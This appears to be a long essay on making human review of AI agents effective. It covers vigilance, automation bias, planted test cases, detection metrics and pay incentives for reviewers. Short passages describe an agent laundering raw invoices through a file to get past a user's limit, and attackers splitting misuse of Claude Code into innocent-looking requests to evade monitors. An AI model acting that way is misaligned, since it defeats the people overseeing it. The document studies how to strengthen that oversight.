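Attentive reviewers can also miss a problem because the request doesn't show it. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.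 Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent. Another display, which joined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do, lowered the figure to 24 per cent, but that further drop was small enough to be chance.

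Watching for long periods also makes people less accurate. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people monitor a simulated radar display for infrequent signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, as *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes it as one of the most robust findings in the field, although researchers still disagree about its cause after 75 years.

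Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, studied a task closer to supervising an AI system. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change it made followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after a longer wait. The sample was tiny, and the volunteers were not pilots. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the decline in performance over a long watch also doesn't appear in every study, and it may be easier to see in a group than in one person. A lab therefore can't take the right shift length from the literature and has to find out when its own reviewers start to miss things.

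People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew in advance what proportion was cancerous. When it was one in ten, they missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Real problems on a review desk are probably much rarer than one in ten.

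Automated advice makes people less accurate when it is wrong. Researchers in Pakistan tested this on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, while those with unaltered suggestions scored 85 per cent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The scores include the three cases with sound advice, so the errors probably reduced accuracy by more on the other three. About 70 per cent of the participants chose to use the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

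Experience only partly protects overseers from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they thought was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

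Reviewers can't be relied on to notice their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

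Activity logs would not have identified the careful reviewers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study either. People who fixed the hidden defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, but they typed for a smaller share of that time, possibly because they were reading. A manager who counted keystrokes or completed reviews would have favoured the people who missed the defect.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reminder to be careful will wear off quickly.

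Most of this evidence comes from students, volunteers and paid testers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research more generally for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks. Professional reviewers who know that missing a problem could hurt someone may do better. A lab can test this by putting problems with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work.

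### Planted cases

Airports already use threat image projection to measure how well screeners work on the job. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags it, the machine displays a message that the threat was fictitious. The software records the share of these images that she catches. At many European airports, a screener whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before she can return to screening.

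Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of the projected threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 of the images, and about a third looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Of the images showing loose items in a tray, 65 per cent looked unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of those showing bags.

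Screeners recognise some of these images as tests, so the 88 per cent probably overstates how many real weapons they would find. If they caught all of the unrealistic third, they caught only about 82 per cent of the rest. They may also learn to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a weapon. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

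Planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and only one display in ten contained one. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extras, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 68 to 76 per cent.

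The benefit depended on which letters were planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O, but the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A review desk that planted only attempts to steal data might therefore get better at spotting theft but not sabotage.

Epping and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. Users received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. Raising the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20 to 50 per cent led users to miss fewer cancerous cells in the rest of their work but wrongly flag more healthy ones. So planted cases may make people better at telling real problems from harmless ones, or only more willing to flag things. Both experiments also used far more planted cases than a lab could realistically use, one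 in six in the first and one in three in the second. It is unknown whether one in a hundred would improve attention.

Planting test cases creates a problem when real cases are very rare. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is real and the lab plants ten fake ones. A reviewer who assumes that an alarming alert is a test will be right about 91 per cent of the time. The lab must require her to respond as if it were real, and someone outside the desk must intercept the test before it wakes a manager or shuts down a model. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text that the tester saw was false, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

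A lab's planted alerts should copy real incidents in their form, timing and surrounding activity, because details such as an account with no history would soon give them away. Each alert should go to only one reviewer and not be reused, so that reviewers can't help colleagues recognize it. The lab can also check for leaks by occasionally showing reviewers a mix of old planted and real problems and asking which were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the detection rate is not a reliable measure of how well they catch real problems.

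### How much a score can show

If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted cases, her estimated detection rate, the share of real problems she flags, is 90 per cent. With only 20 cases, that estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which contains the rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 68 to 99 per cent. A reviewer whose true rate was 68 per cent would catch 18 or more about one time in 40, and one whose true rate was 99 per cent would catch 18 or fewer about as often. The lab can't tell from this score whether this reviewer misses one problem in three or one in a hundred.

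To show with 95 per cent confidence that a reviewer catches at least 95 per cent of planted cases, a lab needs 59 cases without a miss. A reviewer who catches exactly 95 per cent has a 4.8 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95 to the power of 59). With 58 cases the chance would be 5.1 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit. If the lab allows one miss, it needs 93 cases.

Demanding 59 catches in a row would repeat the Air Force's mistake of expecting perfection. A reviewer with a true detection rate of 97 per cent, which is better than the standard requires, has only a 17 per cent chance of catching all 59.

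Monthly scores would be worse. Suppose every reviewer gets five planted cases a month and catches 90 per cent of them in the long run. In any given month, a reviewer has a 59 per cent chance of catching all five and an 8 per cent chance of catching three or fewer. Over a year, her chance of having at least one month that bad is nearly two in three. A manager who called her in after each bad month would mostly be reacting to luck.

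The lab can learn much more about the desk as a whole from the same cases. Forty reviewers with five cases each give the lab 200 results a month. If the desk catches 180, its detection rate is probably between 85 and 94 per cent, provided that the cases resemble real ones. With that many results, the lab can compare the night shift with the day shift, or the first hour with the sixth. It can do this without ranking anyone, and most of what it finds will be about working conditions, which managers can change.

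### Counting false alarms

A reviewer can catch every planted case by flagging every alert, so the lab needs to know her false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases she flags, as well as her detection rate. Suppose one reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted cases and flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, while a colleague catches 19 of 20 but flags 30 per cent of harmless ones. The colleague would rank higher if the lab compared only their detection rates.

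Signal detection theory shows why she is the worse judge. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) traces the theory to a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets, and research on vigilance and automation builds on it. In this theory, every case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Real problems seem more suspicious on average than harmless cases, but the two ranges overlap. She flags every case that seems more suspicious than some threshold.

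Her results therefore depend on both her sensitivity and where she sets her threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which reflects how well she can tell real problems from harmless cases. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more real problems and raises more false alarms, but she doesn't get any better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

Sensitivity, written d′, is calculated as

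d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. For the first reviewer, z is 1.28 for 90 per cent and −2.05 for 2 per cent, so d′ is about 3.3. For her colleague, the values are 1.64 and −0.52, so d′ is about 2.2.

The formula also shows what each would catch if she moved her threshold to match the other's false-alarm rate:

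| | First reviewer | Her colleague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted cases caught | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 2% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Detection rate if she flagged 2% of harmless cases | 90% | 55% |
| Detection rate if she flagged 30% of harmless cases | Over 99% | 95% |
| Total flags from 1,000 alerts, 10 of them real | About 29 | About 307 |

At either threshold the first reviewer catches more. The difference in workload is also large. Out of 1,000 alerts, the colleague would find on average 0.5 more real problems but also raise about 277 more false alarms. Whoever has to read those will soon stop expecting her flags to be real problems.

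A lab that is very worried about missing problems might still want its reviewers to flag more cases. It should then ask the first reviewer to lower her threshold, which takes only an instruction. Raising her colleague's sensitivity would take training, better information or more time per case.

The formula assumes that both kinds of case vary equally around their averages, which may not hold for real alerts. With only 20 planted cases each, the gap in sensitivity is probably real but could still be due to chance. False-alarm rates are easier to estimate because harmless cases are plentiful. The lab should plant some harmless cases too, especially ones that look alarming, or it will learn only how reviewers handle the easy ones.

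The same calculation helps interpret the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. With the fullest display, volunteers refused more of the forbidden requests but also slightly more of the legitimate ones (14 per cent, against 8 per cent with the conventional prompt). On the pooled figures, their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so they apparently became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for its 1,053 testers. If the rate was about 3 per cent, like the refusal rate of ordinary users, the testers' sensitivity was only about 0.8.

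### Second readers, re-review and workload

Having a second person read each case seems an obvious safeguard. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI model that catches 60 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss a hazard only 8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08).

Errors are often related, however. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the software's. Together they stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone.

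The number of rare cases caught also depends on how the lab combines the verdicts. In the blood-cell experiment, the majority vote of seven students missed slightly more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did. This happens whenever each person is more likely to miss a case than to catch it. If people each catch 49 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote of three will catch about 48 per cent. A rule that escalates a case if either of two readers flags it would catch about 74 per cent, but it would also nearly double the false alarms. Experiments on double reading have given mixed results, as Becker and colleagues note. A lab that tries it should at least hide the first reader's verdict from the second.

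Asking reviewers how likely a problem is, instead of whether there is one, may be cheaper. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, a vote among nine users missed about 28 per cent of cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities instead, the researchers could use images with known answers to detect and correct a systematic tendency to underestimate the chance of cancer. The corrected average of nine answers missed about 9 per cent, with false alarms at around 3 per cent. A lab could use its planted cases to make the same correction, though few alerts will have nine reviewers.

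Re-reviewing closed alerts finds misses that planted cases can't, because it uses real alerts. The lab takes a random sample of alerts that reviewers have closed and gives them to someone who doesn't know the original decision. It should mix in some that reviewers escalated, since a re-reviewer who expects only harmless cases will tend to judge them all harmless. Random samples need to be large. If a sample of 300 closed alerts contains no mistakes, the lab can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its closures were wrong. If it closed 10,000 alerts that month, it could still have missed nearly 100 real problems. It should therefore also re-review more of the closures most likely to be wrong, such as very fast ones, and count those results separately from the random sample.

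Limiting reviewers' workload addresses one cause of missed problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. In the second, the reviewer is approving without reading by the three-hundredth harmless request, even though the system looks safer. Sending people more cases can therefore reduce the number of real problems they stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can continue unnoticed for a long time before a real problem gets through.

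A lab can use its own data to limit how long reviewers spend on alerts in a shift. If they catch 92 per cent of planted cases in the first two hours and 75 per cent in the fifth, they should be doing something else by the fifth. The lab then has to hire more people or make its monitors send fewer harmless alerts. It should not simply ask reviewers to work faster, because a reviewer who handles 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift already has less than two and a half minutes for each. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the people who fixed the hidden defects took nearly 11 minutes on average.

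### Reviewers who hand the judgement to an AI model

A reviewer with too many alerts can easily get through them by pasting each one into an AI model, copying its verdict and adding a sentence of her own. Nobody seems to have measured how often professional overseers do this, but users of Claude Code do avoid decisions that the software would otherwise ask them to make. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written a standing rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

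An overseer might get better results by copying a model's answers. Anthropic's automated check scored 89 per cent against its human testers' 13.6 per cent, and a lab would be foolish to ban a tool that good. Copying does harm when it is secret, because the lab believes that a person and a machine have each examined the alert when only a machine has. If the overseer copies the same model that raised or graded the alert, nobody checks for that model's blind spots. Her score on planted cases also reflects the model's skill rather than her own, and the lab may promote her for it.

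AI reviewers vary widely, so the lab needs to know which one it is relying on. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Using several different systems helped a lot, since together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. That is worrying for the review of AI agents, because a log with a missing step may be the only trace of an agent's misconduct. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some of the high scorers may only have flagged more. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems found about half of the errors that researchers had inserted into scientific papers.

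Results also depend on what the AI model can look at. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on drafts about companies' finances that contained planted mistakes. The model caught none of the mistakes without access to the original accounts, 32 per cent when it could look up one line, 48 per cent with three lines and 100 per cent with nine. A reviewer who pastes in only the summary of an alert is probably doing something like the test with no lookups, even if the model's answer is fluent.

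Planted cases can expose secret copying if the lab includes some that it knows the AI tool gets wrong. Suppose a reviewer working on her own would catch half of these difficult cases. She would have about a 3 per cent chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses would be a good reason to ask how she works. They wouldn't prove copying, because she might have reached the same wrong answer herself or trusted the tool too much after reading the log.

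The lab would do better to remove reviewers' reason for secrecy. It can provide an approved tool, which also keeps customers' data out of outside services, and record when reviewers use it. It can ask them to enter their own judgement before the tool's answer appears. If the tool does better than people on some type of alert, the lab should openly let the tool decide those alerts and give reviewers fewer, harder cases with enough time to read them.

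### What labs disclose about human review

Published figures on human review are mostly counts of alerts. At OpenAI, an automated monitor reads the conversations of coding agents used inside the company, including the models' written reasoning. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity that required human review, many of them from deliberate tests. None triggered an alert of the highest severity. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams investigate the alerts. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported through formal channels.

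That last comparison helps check the monitor, but it covers only problems somebody had already noticed. None of these figures shows how many real problems the human reviewers recognised among the 1,000 alerts, or how long they spent on each alert. The absence of alerts at the highest level is good news only if the monitor would have flagged a case that serious.

Anthropic's experiment measured a detection rate for people, but they were paid testers, not the staff who investigate the company's alerts. Outside organisations have tested companies' automated monitoring and found weaknesses in it. A lab could publish comparable results for its human reviewers without revealing anything about individuals. It would need to give the reviewers' overall detection and false-alarm rates, the number of planted cases those rates are based on, and the share of those cases that reviewers recognised as tests.

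## Pay, promotion and the standing of oversight work

Whether a lab should tie its reviewers' pay to their detection rates depends mostly on the parts of the job it can't measure. The standard economic analysis of this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and good writing, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to money.

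### A job with one measured task

Suppose a reviewer divides her day between clearing routine alerts, which the lab can count, and reading doubtful ones closely, which it can't measure. Her pay is

w = αx + β,

where β is her salary, x is her measured output and α is the bonus for each unit of it. Measured output is x = t₁ + ε, where t₁ is the time she spends clearing alerts and ε is luck. The time she spends on close reading, t₂, doesn't affect her pay. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

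αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

C is the cost of her effort in money terms. The last term is what she would give up to avoid an unpredictable income, where r measures how much she dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. She can't change that term by working differently, so she weighs only the bonus against the effort. She adds time to each task until the last hour costs her as much as it earns. Close reading earns her nothing, so she does it only until more of it would cost her something.

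She will still do some close reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do that much for a salary. Say that she would willingly spend four hours a day on each task, and that departing from this costs her, in dollars,

C = 50[(t₁ − 4)² + (t₂ − 4)² + (t₁ − 4)(t₂ − 4)].

The final product makes the tasks compete, because extra time on one makes time on the other more tiring. Her best choice is then t₁ = 4 + α/75 and t₂ = 4 − α/150. If an hour of clearing alerts is worth $100 to the lab and an hour of close reading $300, the bonus has these effects (all the figures are invented):

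| Bonus per hour of clearing | Hours clearing | Hours reading closely | Total hours | Daily value to the lab, before pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | $1,600 |
| $75 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | $1,550 |
| $150 | 6 | 3 | 9 | $1,500 |
| $300 | 8 | 2 | 10 | $1,400 |

With the largest bonus, the reviewer works two hours longer and clears twice as many alerts. Her manager will probably think the scheme is a success, even though the lab is getting less from her than before.

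For a case like this, the best bonus is

α = (V₁ − sV₂) / (1 + rσ²k).

V₁ is the value to the lab of an extra hour on the measured task, clearing alerts, and V₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, close reading. The reviewer gives up s hours of close reading for each extra hour she spends clearing alerts, and k is how much the bonus must rise to get that extra hour. Here s is ½, so the top line of the formula is 100 − 150, or −50. A negative bonus would fine her for clearing alerts, and she could avoid the fine by clearing fewer, so the lab should pay a flat salary. If close reading were worth only $100 an hour, the best bonus would be $50 if the count of cleared alerts were perfectly reliable, and less if it were noisy.

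### When a flat salary is better

Flat pay is better when the unmeasured work is valuable and competes with the measured work for time. In the extreme case, the reviewer doesn't care how she divides her hours, so even a tiny bonus leads her to spend all of them on the measured task. If the job is also worthless without the unmeasured part, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract has no bonus, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Some review work is close to this, because clearing every routine alert achieves little if the reviewer misses the one real attack.

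The argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of careful work for a salary alone. If a reviewer would do none, a bonus for the measured task can't reduce it. The tasks may also help each other. Someone who studies the escalation rules for an exam may then recognise violations faster, in which case s is negative and rewarding the measured task improves both. To check whether the tasks compete or help each other, a lab can see whether reviewers catch fewer planted cases as they clear alerts faster.

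A lab could also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with a bonus, and the rest in another, with little or no bonus. For example, one team could clear routine alerts while another investigates difficult ones. But somebody would have to sort the alerts first. The attackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 split their work into requests that looked innocent, so their alerts might well have gone to the team handling routine ones.

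### Paying overseers by results

Each obvious measure of an overseer's work would distort it in a different way:

| Basis of pay | How she could earn more | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test scores | Drill the likely questions, or get them in advance | Score-gaming |
| Cases closed | Choose easy alerts and close doubtful ones quickly | Cherry-picking |
| Problems found | Flag trivial cases, or report one problem as three | Padding |
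| Releases approved on time | Resolve doubts in the product's favour | Rubber-stamping |

Promotion can have the same effect as a bonus, as it did at Malmstrom, where commanders promoted people on their test scores.

Paying for problems found, which looks the most sensible option because finding them is the purpose of the job, gives a reviewer nothing for establishing that a model is safe or for suggesting a change that would prevent problems. It could also pay someone who flags nearly everything more than a colleague with better judgement. The lab could deduct money for false alarms, but some alerts remain ambiguous even after investigation, and reviewers would learn not to report those.

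Paying for releases approved on time is worse than the others because it rewards a result the reviewer may need to prevent. Paying for cases closed at least rewards part of her job. Even without such a bonus in her contract, a shared target to launch by March or a large holding of company shares gives her much the same incentive.

### Where performance pay has worked

Bonuses do work in some jobs. In the mid-1990s Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windscreens, began paying its installers per windscreen instead of per hour. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the gain came from the same people producing more, and most of the rest from the company attracting and keeping faster workers. Quality didn't collapse, because a badly fitted windscreen soon leaked or broke, and the company could trace it to the installer, who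 had to redo the job unpaid.

Incentive pay has had a success even in teaching, the example that Holmstrom and Milgrom began with. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman randomly assigned schools to a scheme that paid teachers for pupils' gains in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in those schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus, so teaching the rewarded and unrewarded subjects was apparently complementary. But absence was common among teachers in rural India, so they probably had more room to increase their effort than reviewers on a competent desk would.

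An experiment with tax officials in Punjab, Pakistan, is closer to oversight work, because these officials check other people and can be bribed. Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken found that revenue grew 46 per cent faster where officials received a share of what they collected. The extra money came from a small number of properties that officials began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax but reported higher bribes, which the government had not been measuring. Presumably, officials who could earn a bonus by taxing a property properly wanted a larger bribe to undertax it.

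Labelling thousands of simple cases resembles fitting windscreens, because the output can be counted and a second reader can trace mistakes to the person who made them. A modest bonus for accurate work over several months could be reasonable there, if the lab regularly checks a random sample. It would be riskier for reviewers who handle ambiguous cases. A bonus for the whole desk would avoid ranking individuals, but it would give colleagues a reason to warn each other about planted cases.

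### How missileers judged their own standing

The Air Force gave missileers reasons to doubt that careful work was worthwhile, although it didn't pay them by results. In November 2012, more than a year before the cheating became public, the general in charge of the missile wings asked for help with signs of stress among his staff. The Air Force gave RAND, a research organisation, 90 days to investigate.

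RAND's *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting 20th Air Force* describes 30 focus groups with 127 people at the three missile bases. Of these, 112 were service members and 15 were spouses. Only 13 of the service members were missileers, and the others included guards, mechanics and cooks. Participants answered a questionnaire before each discussion so that the most talkative members could not influence everyone's answers.

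The missileers averaged 4.4 on a 1-to-7 burnout scale, where 4 or more indicates burnout. Junior guards and cooks had the same average. Missileers strongly agreed that they had a lot of responsibility (4.4 out of 5) but tended to disagree that they enjoyed the job (2.4). Maintenance team leaders also called their work stressful, but they enjoyed it (4.1) and scored only 2.8 for burnout. RAND suggests that enjoying a job may protect people from the effects of stress.

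In written comments, 11 of the 13 missileers complained about staffing and 12 complained about leadership or culture. People in the focus groups described a fear of making mistakes and leaders who asked for opinions but then ignored them. They also thought the rewards were backwards. The Air Force kept good performers in the missile fields to cover for others, but often sent people who misbehaved to other bases, where many of the good performers wanted to go. Many participants said the only way to get noticed was to do something wrong.

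RAND's thirteen volunteers can't represent about 500 missileers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to attend. RAND also had no comparison group outside the missile force. A spokesman for Air Force Global Strike Command responded that much larger surveys, one with over 3,500 participants and another with over 7,000, should also be considered. He said morale at the missile wings was close to the Air Force average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout*. A Pentagon task force had also found "improved morale" among nuclear staff in April 2013, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line* reported.

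Larger surveys are better for estimating an average, but people who fear the consequences of a mistake may not answer an official survey frankly. RAND's discussions revealed the same perfectionism and micromanagement that investigators found at Malmstrom a year later. The researchers briefed Air Force leaders soon after finishing in February 2013, when officers at Malmstrom had already been sharing answers for over a year. The leaders had a warning about the culture, though not the cheating, nearly a year before the scandal.

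### What leaders said and what they paid for

The Air Force's leaders told missileers that their work was vital, but Lowther argues that old trucks and overdue repairs were a clear sign to crews that it was not. Nobody had scrubbed the launch centres from top to bottom since they were built. Officers who wanted promotion had heard the saying "If you're not in space, you're not in the race" for years.

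Lieutenant General Wilson denied that missiles were a career dead end, pointing out that 12 serving generals had once been missileers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But those generals had built their careers largely while the missile and space professions were merged, so some may have risen by leaving missiles. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel conceded in a statement published by the Department of Defense that the nuclear forces had suffered from "a consistent lack of investment and support".

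From 1 October 2014, the Air Force paid officers in the missile fields up to $300 a month extra. "The nuclear mission is our number one mission", said Secretary James in Sukach (2014), *SecAF announces incentive pay for nuclear career fields*. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AF approves special pay for nuclear career fields* (2014), the purpose was to get people to volunteer for these jobs and perform them. Because the payment depended on the post, not on scores, it could attract people to missile duty without encouraging them to focus on whatever the Air Force measured.

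For a new second lieutenant on $34,862 a year, the full bonus meant a rise of about 10 per cent. It made missileers the highest-paid lieutenants in the service, according to *Missileers are now highest-paid lieutenants thanks to bonuses* (Everstine, 2015). The number of cadets in the Air Force's university training programme who ranked missile duty among their top three choices rose from none in 2013 to 65 in 2014. Major General Garrett Harencak attributed the increase mostly to the bonus, but the Air Force announced it only in mid-September, and some cadets may have chosen before then. New scholarships for future missileers and the attention from generals may also have helped.

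The bonus was only part of the spending. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* lists $161 million moved to the missile force in 2014, another $150 million identified for 2015, and nearly 1,100 extra posts in Global Strike Command. It also lists a new medal and permission to put a four-star general in charge of the command. The extra posts probably helped crews more than the medal did, since staffing had been one of their main complaints.

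Career prospects took longer to change. The Air Force first had missile officers spend three years on crew and then three as instructors or evaluators. According to an article on MilitarySpot, this was not enough because the missile force still had to move many officers into other professions after their first assignment. Its leaders planned to recruit fewer people and keep all of them, so that a new lieutenant could expect a full career in missiles.

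It is hard to tell how much morale improved. A year after the scandal, Lowther found that some airmen were waiting to see whether the changes would last, and that experienced missileers worried the next commander would move the money elsewhere. For a 2021 report, GAO interviewed guards but not missileers. Guards who patrolled the missile fields said the extra pay had helped morale. But staff also said funding, especially for equipment and vehicles, did not always match the priority leaders claimed to give the mission. Some had bought cold-weather gear with their own money.

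The Defense Department used surveys of its units to judge whether its reforms were working, but GAO found the data from 2014 to 2019 unreliable for that purpose, partly because of low response rates and missing data. By May 2021 the department had closed 165 of the 247 items on its list of reforms, but it had no sound measure of whether the people doing the work felt any better about it. Retention rates might have been more informative, and Global Strike Command was then in the early stages of a plan that would probably include them.

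### The standing of safety staff at AI companies

AI safety researchers need computing power for much of their work, roughly as missile crews needed trucks and spare parts. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never gave it anything close to the promised share.

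Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right, and that the company had much more to do and was committed to doing it. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left. Such accounts come mostly from people who were unhappy enough to leave, and the departures may have had several causes. The promise of computing power is better evidence than general complaints about culture, because staff could compare what they were promised with what they received.

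Owning shares creates a more direct conflict of interest. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, over three times its valuation a year earlier. Employees who hold shares gain financially when a release raises the company's value.

Shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster could make them worthless, but this incentive is often too weak. Suppose a release committee member holds $2 million in shares, a delay would cut their value by 1 per cent, and releasing now carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that wipes them out. The delay would cost her $20,000, while releasing now would cost her $2,000 on average. She would be better off releasing the model, even if the disaster did far more damage to the public than the whole company is worth.

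Promotion and appointment matter as well as pay. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders whom the Safety Advisory Group advises also appoint its members to one-year terms. A member who often recommends delay therefore depends for reappointment on the leaders she frustrates.

Anthropic gave oversight a higher rank in October 2024, when it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out its policy on severe risks. Product managers can't easily overrule a founder, but few people have more to gain from the company's growth. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

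### What banks do

Banks have a similar problem with the risk and compliance officers who check their traders and lenders. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, set out principles for paying these officers. Their pay must be independent of the business they oversee and high enough to reflect the importance of their role. European Union law makes the first principle binding. Banks must judge these officers on the objectives of their own function, and a board committee must directly oversee the pay of the most senior ones. European guidelines add that most of the pay for all these officers should be fixed.

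There is some evidence that the standing of risk officers matters. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli rated large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This doesn't prove that higher pay made them safer, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well.

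The European rules don't eliminate the conflict. They generally require banks to pay at least half of senior staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments, so a risk officer may still benefit when the whole bank does well. The conflict is smaller at a bank with many lines of business than at a lab whose value depends heavily on its next model.

The White House accord has no comparable rules on pay, but a lab could adopt the banks' rules voluntarily and go further on shares. It could fix the dollar value of release committee members' share awards when they are appointed and pay that amount in cash over several years, regardless of the share price. Members would also need to sell the shares they already hold or hand over control of them. Their total pay should match that of senior product staff, or the best candidates will choose product work and staff will see oversight as a lesser career.

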